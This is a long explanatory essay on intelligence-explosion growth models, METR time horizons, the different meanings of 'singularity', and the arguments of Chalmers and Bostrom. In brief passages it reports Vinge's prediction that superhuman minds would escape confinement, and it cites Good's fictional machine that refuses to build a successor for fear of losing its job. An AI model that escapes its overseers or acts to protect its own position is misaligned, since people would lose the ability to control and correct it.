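A ceiling and a shortest generation time together produce the trajectory that Ord finds quite plausible, which he divides into four phases. In phase 0, humans do all the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises and the curve is super-exponential. In phase 2, the rounds can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. In phase 3, progress slows and A levels off as it approaches its ceiling.

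The level of the plateau is much harder to predict. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, so there may be a limit to intelligence as such. Much lower limits are also possible. The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may fall far short of the best possible design. The available data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills, particularly those that people cannot put into words. The first system may also be unable to get very far. Growth could also stop because the system becomes too large or complex to manage, like Good's brain with too many neurons.

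So two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. Ord warns against assuming that the result would be perfectly rational or know everything.

### Infinities that come from the measure

So far A has been "some measure of capability", but the choice of measure matters. Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, so many models use A for efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of compute. Ord notes that these models describe an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence.

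If a quantity A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, which is why people can look at the same chess ratings and disagree about whether progress has been exponential. But taking logarithms does not remove an asymptote, because if A passes every limit by some date, so does log A. The choice of scale therefore matters less for deciding whether growth is singular than for deciding whether it is super-exponential.

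A graph of progress can mislead when one measure goes to infinity while another stops at a finite value. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right and gains one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per mistake starts at 10, rises to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. A graph of tasks per mistake would look like an explosion, even though the score rose steadily from 90% to 100%.

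Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe this. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole with singularities at its centre and at its outer boundary, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the event horizon came from the choice of coordinates. An infinite time between failures is like that singularity, because using a different measure removes it.

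Efficiency could also be a misleading measure of ability. An AI system with unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would excel at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. On other tasks, performance might level off however much compute the system has.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

The same problem affects one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases this measure on how long tasks take people. METR times skilled professionals on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a task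 takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent with this horizon can't do everything that a person can do in two hours. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR compares the human times with those of a new hire who doesn't yet know the project.

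If an agent has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in each hour's worth of work, it will finish half of all tasks that are about 69 hours long, so its time horizon is about 69 hours. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises to about 693 hours. As the chance approaches zero, the horizon goes to infinity. So Ord treats the time horizon as something like a time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that the agent could do tasks of any length, of the kind METR uses, with perfect reliability.

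Such a machine could plausibly take over a great deal of programming. But the tasks do not test whether it can learn on the job, learn from a few examples or think of anything original, so it might still be unable to do these things. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same sort, or use far less compute. Ord also sees little reason why an infinite horizon would make generation times collapse, because the horizon measures how long a task an agent can manage, not how quickly it works.

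There is good evidence that a long horizon on METR's tasks does not carry over to other work. METR (2026) found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

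*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the comparison is even roughly right, METR's horizon greatly overstates how much of a research project an AI system can handle alone.

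For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fits the time horizons much better than a hyperbolic one, which the equation gives when p is above 1. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

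Even if a doubling time is sound, each doubling may not be an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon that rises quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range might look like accelerating progress even when ability is growing steadily.

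### What observers can tell from growth rates

Rising growth rates show that growth is faster than exponential while they last, but not that it is singular. Suppose a good measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows about 310-fold in the first year and remains finite at every later date. Someone who considered only the first equation would wrongly conclude from the first three months that p is above 1, and would start looking for the date of the asymptote.

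Watching for longer doesn't help much either. The p = 1.5 curve and the curve that squares itself every year both double in the first 12 months. After three years, the p = 1.5 curve, which is singular, has grown 68-fold. The other curve has no asymptote, but it has grown 128-fold, and it stays ahead until the 39th month. An observer who had to pick the singular curve from three years of perfect data would probably pick the wrong one.

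Near the threshold of p = 1, small errors in the data can change the forecast. With p = 0.95, the first four doublings take 12, 12.4, 12.9 and 13.3 months. With p = 1.05, they take 12, 11.6, 11.2 and 10.8 months. Existing tests of AI could easily miss this difference, yet in the first case each doubling takes longer than the last forever, while in the second the curve has a vertical asymptote after 29 years.

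Ord concludes more generally that whether growth is singular depends on the whole course of the process, including levels that no system has reached, so measurements over a limited range cannot settle the question without strong assumptions about the rest. He would still count an exponent above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

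We can infer little about the shape of a growth curve from a single higher growth rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Even if the estimate is exactly right, a doubled pace is equally consistent with a one-off speed-up, the first stretch of Ord's phase 1, and the early part of a singular curve.

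Generation times would be more informative. If an AI company's training runs and research cycles keep getting shorter, the loop is moving towards the conditions for singular growth. If they stop getting shorter, generation times have probably reached their minimum. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report these times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

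The shape of the curve is also a poor guide to the danger. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. The curve would keep its old shape, with no asymptote, but the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

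## What "singularity" has been used to mean

In mathematics, the date of a vertical asymptote is a singularity because the function has no finite value there. Futurists use the word much more loosely, for various turning points in the history of technology, and often with what Ord calls "an almost mystical undertone". Hardly any of them mean that something would become infinite. A few writers have defined the word fairly precisely, but their definitions differ enough that a singularity could happen in one sense but not another.

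### Ulam's report of a conversation

The oldest use of "singularity" that later writers cite comes from Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), a long memorial article about the mathematician's life and work. Von Neumann, who founded much of game theory and worked on early electronic computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam, also a mathematician, had known him for 25 years.

Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These made humanity appear to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue as we know it.

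This sentence is Ulam's summary of his conversation with von Neumann, though Kurzweil and others quote it as von Neumann's own words. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's remark just before it but not around this sentence, so either man may have chosen the word "singularity". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not approach any value, not even infinity. Ulam doesn't explain whether they had that meaning in mind. In this sentence, he describes only change that seems to be speeding up towards a point where life as people know it has to end. He doesn't mention thinking machines or predict what would come afterwards.

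### Vinge and the limit of foresight

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, connected the word with greater-than-human intelligence. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short piece about it for the magazine Omni.

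That piece appeared in January 1983, although History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* gives January 1993. The dictionary cites page 10 of the January 1983 issue and has an image of the page. Vinge lists the piece under the same month in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* and calls it his first attempt at the subject in print. The 1993 date probably comes from confusing the piece with his better-known essay, which came out that year.

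In Omni, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a singularity, which he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" because nobody could see into it. He was thinking partly of novelists like himself, who couldn't realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future if greater minds were coming soon. He joked that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

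Vinge's singularity is a prediction horizon, a point beyond which humans cannot foresee events because technology has created smarter minds that shape them. Von Neumann also expected an unknowable future, but to Vinge he seemed to be thinking of ordinary technological progress. Without smarter-than-human minds, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The fuller statement is a talk he gave at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

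- Developers might build computers that are superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might "wake up", together with their users, as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than building a mind from nothing. He estimated that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

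The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge concluded from this trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

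He also described what he would expect if no singularity was coming. Hardware would stop improving early in the new century, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. People would have very powerful machines, but none of them would ever wake up, and the period would probably look like a golden age.

Vinge's case for unpredictability depends on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind that is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. People would find it hard to keep up with a weakly superhuman mind, but given time they could in principle have reached its conclusions themselves, so only the strong kind gives much reason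 to think the future would be incomprehensible.

### Kurzweil's smooth curves

Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" for something he thinks people can chart in advance. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that evolution speeds itself up because each stage uses the methods the previous stage produced, and he counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Cells took billions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and by 2001 he thought fundamental changes in technology took only a few years each.

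Any particular technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then fast, then leveling off as it reaches its limits. Kurzweil claims that a new technology then takes over, so the overall trend continues. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 well-known machines from the twentieth century and found that the computing speed $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

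He explains the shortening doubling times with a small model. Suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. The result is ordinary exponential growth. Now let spending on computers grow exponentially too. Each year more machines contribute to knowledge, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and computing power follows a double exponential, which has no asymptote. (The formula Kurzweil prints for this simplifies to something slower, but his assumptions do give a double exponential.)

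By similar reasoning, Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as about 20,000 years at the pace of 2000. If the pace simply doubled every ten years, the total would be about 15,000 years, but he thinks the doubling is getting faster.

The evidence for these claims is better for computing than for technology in general. The forty-nine machines are a real data set, even if Kurzweil chose famous ones. But "the rate of progress" has no agreed unit, and even for computing, the claim that a new technology always takes over rests on four past changes.

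People associate Kurzweil's Singularity with 2045, as Alignment Forum notes in its summary of the term. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that people will become effectively a billion times more intelligent in that year, because they will merge with the AI they have built. Good pictured machines that far surpass human intelligence, whereas Kurzweil expects people to become part of the greater intelligence and insists that the resulting civilisation will still be human.

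### Why almost nobody means a literal singularity

*Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and takes the function to be the rate of progress. Kurzweil rejects this reading, though it is a natural one. In 2001 he wrote that growth would only appear infinite to people with present-day minds, and that mathematically there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture". He was firmer in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly's criticism of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. There he said that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but it is hard to see past the boundary.

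He also agreed with Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. This makes it less obvious why the singularity should have a date. Kurzweil's answer is that the same growth matters more once the numbers are large. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, which had a far greater effect on the world even though the curve had the same shape.

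On this account, 2045 is the year when a smooth curve passes a level that Kurzweil considers transformative. Someone who accepted the same curve could choose a different level and get a different date.

Vinge did not mean a literal infinity either, and he thought the word's greatest weakness was probably that it suggested one. He liked the word because it conveyed the idea of a place where a simple, smooth model fails and people need a more complicated description.

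CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on a Princeton University blog, goes further and finds no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. It argues that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity in finite time. The first claim is too strong, because human population grew faster than exponentially for a long time, though that growth eventually slowed and so gives little support for expecting a real infinity. The second claim is right, since a double exponential grows faster than an exponential but is still finite at every point in time.

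### Yudkowsky's three schools

People had come to use "singularity" for so many things that Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the serious uses into three schools of thought. For each school, he separated a fairly modest core claim from a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

| School | Main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, including AI. |
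| Event horizon | Vinge | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as smart, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that creates smarter minds closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, on average, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

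Yudkowsky's "event horizon" is the same idea as the prediction horizon. His intelligence explosion is slightly broader than the usual one because it can also involve people with enhanced intelligence. For example, if engineers connect brains to computers, the people with the best connections might design the next generation of connections.

The core claims support one another. If technology speeds up, smarter minds will probably arrive sooner, and if smarter minds speed up technology further, the future will be stranger. But the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress should leave the old trend once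 the minds behind it run at the speed of transistors.

The remaining pair also conflict. The claim that self-improving minds will rapidly reach superintelligence is a prediction about what happens after minds become smarter than human. If that future were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could know whether those minds would keep improving themselves or lose interest.

Much of the disagreement concerns only what comes after the first superhuman mind. Someone can, without contradiction, use a smooth curve up to that point to estimate when foresight will fail, as Vinge did when he based his dates on the trend in hardware.

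The three schools are better for classifying claims than people, because neither Vinge nor Kurzweil fits entirely inside one. In his 1993 essay, Vinge quotes Good's famous passage at length and expects greater minds to create still greater ones on an ever shorter time scale. Kurzweil imagines scientists who become a million times more intelligent and a million times faster by changing their own thought processes, so that they make a century of progress in an hour. That is close to an intelligence explosion, though he presents it as a continuation of the same curve.

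Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three together into "Singularity paste". The definition in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives some idea of what he meant, since it covers a point at which innovation radically transforms society, the moment when AI outpaces human intelligence, and the transition to posthumanity. The definition fairly records how people use the word, but an argument for one of these ideas doesn't necessarily support the others.

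He left out other definitions because they came without an argument. One was the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Such a moment may well come, but nothing further follows from calling it the singularity.

### Whether anything beyond the horizon can be foreseen

Vinge's strong claim had met serious criticism nearly a decade earlier. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, though Good, who was invited, was not one of them. Vinge answered the comments, and a two-week debate on an email list followed. A selection from the discussion was republished as a book chapter, Brin, Broderick and colleagues' *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013). The group objected most often to Vinge's claim that the world after superhuman intelligence would be unknowable,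 whereas he was used to hearing people doubt that machines could ever match a human mind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that this claim means both that nobody knows much about such a world and that nobody could. If so, there would be no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since no one could anticipate the effect of anything they did beforehand. Bostrom, however, thought some predictions were reasonable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. And if people knew what a superintelligence valued, they would know roughly what it would try to bring about, though not the details.

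The prediction about space assumes that a superintelligence would want to expand. The prediction about values is more useful, but only if the superintelligence's makers know which values it has. Bostrom assumed in 1998 that it would share their values unless they made a serious mistake.

The physicist Michael Nielsen made the safer argument that greater intelligence does not change the laws of physics, so a superintelligence very probably could not send signals faster than light. Quantum mechanics also forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that no computer of any known kind can solve certain problems efficiently, and in practice no mind could solve them. Nielsen added that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would win, but it would have been silly to treat every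 outcome as equally likely.

Hanson also disputed a comparison Vinge liked, that people would understand superhumans about as well as goldfish understand people. He replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can and have sciences that study minds in general. Groups of people, he added, also understand things that no member of the group does. He therefore expected the future to get gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than become unforeseeable at some sharp boundary.

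Hal Finney, who took part in the email debate, argued that even insects can predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly doesn't know why people do most of what they do, but it treats them as large animals that might be dangerous and flies away.

Hanson's reply is weaker than it seems, because Vinge's claim was about foresight, and he could accept that people might understand a great deal afterwards. A person might be able to follow a superintelligence's explanation of an invention they had no chance of predicting, just as a club chess player can follow a grandmaster's commentary on a move they would never have found.

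Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict its every move, you could play as well as it did. But someone who barely knows the rules can predict that Deep Blue will make only legal moves and will beat a beginner, even with no idea how the game will go. This supports a weaker claim, that people could not foresee what greater minds would invent or how they would reach their goals, though they could rule some things out and might foresee the broad direction.

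Vinge more or less accepted this. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. During the debate he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had never held the strong version consistently. In his 1993 essay, he predicts that greater minds would escape confinement and exchange thoughts at very high speed, and he tells readers that they can still influence how the process begins.

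Hanson was disappointed, and concluded that Vinge just meant that big changes would come when superhumans did. That is a fair complaint about the weaker claim, which is much less dramatic and makes the horizon a matter of degree. The weaker claim still matters in practice, because it implies that a government should rely less on detailed forecasts of a world with superintelligence and more on limits and whatever it could establish about the system's goals. Kurzweil similarly thinks that seeing past the Singularity is difficult, but that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after it.

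### Four imagined futures

Bostrom also asked how to describe a future in which superintelligence arrives and progress becomes almost vertical, but the results are predictable. People could say that a singularity had occurred and Vinge had been wrong about it, or that no singularity had occurred. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question that was still worth settling. One way to settle it is to apply each sense of "singularity" separately to futures that fit some senses but not others.

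In one possible future, human researchers keep technology improving at the same exponential rate for a century, and forecasters who extend the curve are right every time. In a second, a laboratory accidentally creates a superintelligent system after decades of slow progress, but nobody, including the system itself, can improve it further. In a third, AI systems redesign themselves in ever larger steps and break with every earlier trend, while economists and engineers correctly predict the effects on the world. In a fourth, there is no AI, but biologists find a way to raise children far more intelligent than anyone now alive, who grow up to run a society that nobody foresaw.

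| Imagined future | Accelerating change | Prediction horizon | Intelligence explosion | Singular growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential progress for a century | Yes | No | No | No |
| One sudden jump to superintelligence, then no more | No | Yes | No | No |
| Explosive self-improvement with well-forecast effects | No | No | Yes | Possible, but not required |
| A society made unpredictable by biology, with no AI | No | Yes | No | No |

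Some of these entries depend on details. Kurzweil might find the first future too slow, since in his theory the growth rate also rises. The second has a horizon only if the superintelligence is free to shape events, because one that nobody switched on would leave the future as predictable as before. Vinge might also hesitate to count the second as a singularity, since he once called the runaway the essence of the Singularity.

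The fourth future would become an intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's broader sense if the children produced still cleverer children, and so on. If biology made society unpredictable in some other way, for instance through engineered diseases, Vinge's sense would not apply, because no greater minds would be involved. Ulam's sense might, since life as people know it could still end.

None of the four senses of "singularity" implies all the others. Accelerating change, a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion each appear in the table without the other two. Singular growth can also occur without an intelligence explosion. The equation that fits most of human population history has an asymptote, but neither AI nor any greater mind contributed to that growth. Evidence for one sense may therefore provide little evidence for the others. For example, Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines is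 evidence of accelerating change in computing, but it can't show whether an AI system that improves AI would set off an explosion, because people designed every machine on it.

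## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good gave the argument in a few sentences and left most of its assumptions unstated. In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt it as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels of ability:

- AI, in his sense, is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
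- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs as follows, with "unless something prevents it" attached to every line:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, which is slower than most believers in an intelligence explosion expect. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

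Hanson objected that this conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied in 2012 that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. At that rate, three centuries would add 90 points, which might reach AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a human and a mouse.

### What could prevent the outcome

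Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a lack of resources. Motivational defeaters involve a lack of will. People might decide that superintelligence would be bad and stop the research, or the machines might not want to build successors, like the one in Good's science fiction story that feared losing its job.

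Chalmers deliberately defines "defeater" narrowly, which makes the conclusion a substantive claim about what intelligent systems are able to build. A treaty that halted AI research would not refute that claim. If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivially true.

Chalmers admits that the line between a situational defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry. Suppose an AI can design a better successor but can't get enough chips to train it. You could call the shortage a situational defeater, or say that the AI lacks the capacity to create the successor. The choice matters because many doubts about an explosion concern chips, electricity and training time. If a shortage of compute counts as a defeater, someone who expects it to stall AI research can accept all of Chalmers's premises and still expect no explosion.

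### Up to human level and just past it

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers answers that his argument can measure intelligence entirely by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understands. Bostrom and Carl Shulman raised a subtler problem with the evolutionary argument. Even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, any beings who consider the question must live on a planet where it did, so our own existence can't show that the process is easy.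 Chalmers therefore came to rely mainly on the argument from the brain.

AI companies have instead trained neural networks on data, a method Chalmers listed among the other possibilities. The engineer Igor Aleksander, one of his critics, argued that nobody could design a system more intelligent than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers replied that machine learning might produce such a system in a quite different way. Developers have since built very capable language models without a complete theory of how people think, so Aleksander's objection looks weak.

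Premise 2 depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

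To reject premise 2, you would have to think either that humans are close to the peak of possible intelligence or that people's ability to build intelligent systems stops exactly at the human level. Either is possible, but would be a strange coincidence.

### The proportionality thesis

Good's reasoning supports premise 3. Suppose some people build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the machine is also 10% better at designing intelligent machines, it can improve by 10% on the best machine they could build, which is the machine itself. Its successor can do the same. Fifty such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold.

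Each step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks attacking this thesis is the most promising way to resist the argument, and he lists three ways the thesis might fail. There might be an upper limit to intelligence. Returns might diminish, so that the gains shrink each round and the process levels off. Or intelligence might correlate poorly with design ability.

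The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of gains can continue forever without passing a limit if each gain is much smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each machine must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. This reply keeps the argument valid but does little to answer the substance of the objection, because if gains shrink as McDermott described, the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper concentrated on that thesis, although seven of the 26 contributions were wholeheartedly sceptical.

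The thesis needs to hold only for one kind of AI that people can build, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that replaces a single measure of intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is something people care about, and large enough gains in G produce gains in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If better programmers build still better programmers, and programming ability brings reasoning ability with it, both will explode. This version avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but it requires showing that the two capacities rise together. Chalmers finds this more plausible when H is the ability to do science than when it is the ability to be happy.

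Even if every premise is true, growth doesn't have to accelerate, because steady growth of 10% a year would also lead to superintelligence within decades. Chalmers argues for a faster process by adding the assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than human brains, but he doesn't calculate how fast the process would be.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom tried to describe the speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). His chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion* contains a simple equation:

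rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. The effort comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world, and the system itself. At first the system contributes very little. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where it begins to contribute more than everybody else combined.

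If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, its intelligence grows exponentially, because twice the intelligence means twice the effort. Bostrom gets faster growth by also assuming that, before the crossover, people apply a constant effort c and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if each unit of improvement gets easier as the system improves. Recalcitrance must therefore equal 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence, and the rate of improvement is then c × I.

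Now the system adds its own effort, which Bostrom sets equal to its intelligence, so the rate becomes (c + I) × I. Intelligence enters twice because a smarter system works harder on the problem and the problem also gets easier. When I is large, the rate is close to I squared, so the growth exponent p is about 2 and the curve has an asymptote.

Intelligence doubles 7.5 months after the crossover, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. The 17.9 is rounded down slightly, since the equation gives about 17.97 months, less than a day before the asymptote. Even tenfold growth takes 15.5 months. Bostrom adds that the assumption would fail as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

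The same equation shows how much depends on recalcitrance. All three cases in the table begin at the crossover with the same speed of improvement, and people contribute the same effort as before.

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance … | First doubling | Thousandfold growth | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months | Hyperbolic, with an asymptote |
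| stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13.5 years | Exponential |
| rises in proportion | 15 months | about 2,150 years | Roughly a straight line |

The cases differ by only a few months at the first doubling, but the thousandfold growth takes a year and a half in one and two millennia in another.

Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. Programmers might be missing one key insight, and the system might improve suddenly once they found it. There might also be an "overhang", a stock of resources that the system can suddenly use. For example, a machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old but enormously faster could absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Enough computers might also already exist to run vast numbers of copies of the system.

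Members of an online reading group made a good objection in *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of this chapter. Developers would probably use up such resources on the way to human-level AI, since reading more text and buying more chips also help a weaker system. Companies have largely done this, training language models on much of the public internet long before the models could do most of what people do. One reader suggested that a system might be unable to use the resources until it crossed some threshold, but that would require an explanation of why there would be a threshold.

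Bostrom also argued that a fast takeoff doesn't require low recalcitrance, because optimisation power could rise quickly enough to make up for it. This is the stronger part of his case. A successful project would attract money and staff, and eventually the system would do most of the work. A reader in the same group replied that projects attract new interest all the time without outgrowing the rest of the world's efforts. AI differs from most projects because its product might do the research. The objection is partly fair, though, because Bostrom doesn't estimate how far away the crossover is.

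### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky put the question in economic terms in 2013, perhaps more clearly than anyone else. Thinking can produce better algorithms and faster or additional computers, which can produce more thinking. He asks how much additional thinking you get from reinvesting some in this way, and whether that return rises or falls as you continue. He compares this to a bondholder who gets richer at an increasing pace only by reinvesting the interest.

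On this view, whether a machine that can build a better machine leads to an intelligence explosion depends mainly on whether the returns to further improvement increase or diminish. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the existing models, so a modest mistake about the returns can change the forecast completely.

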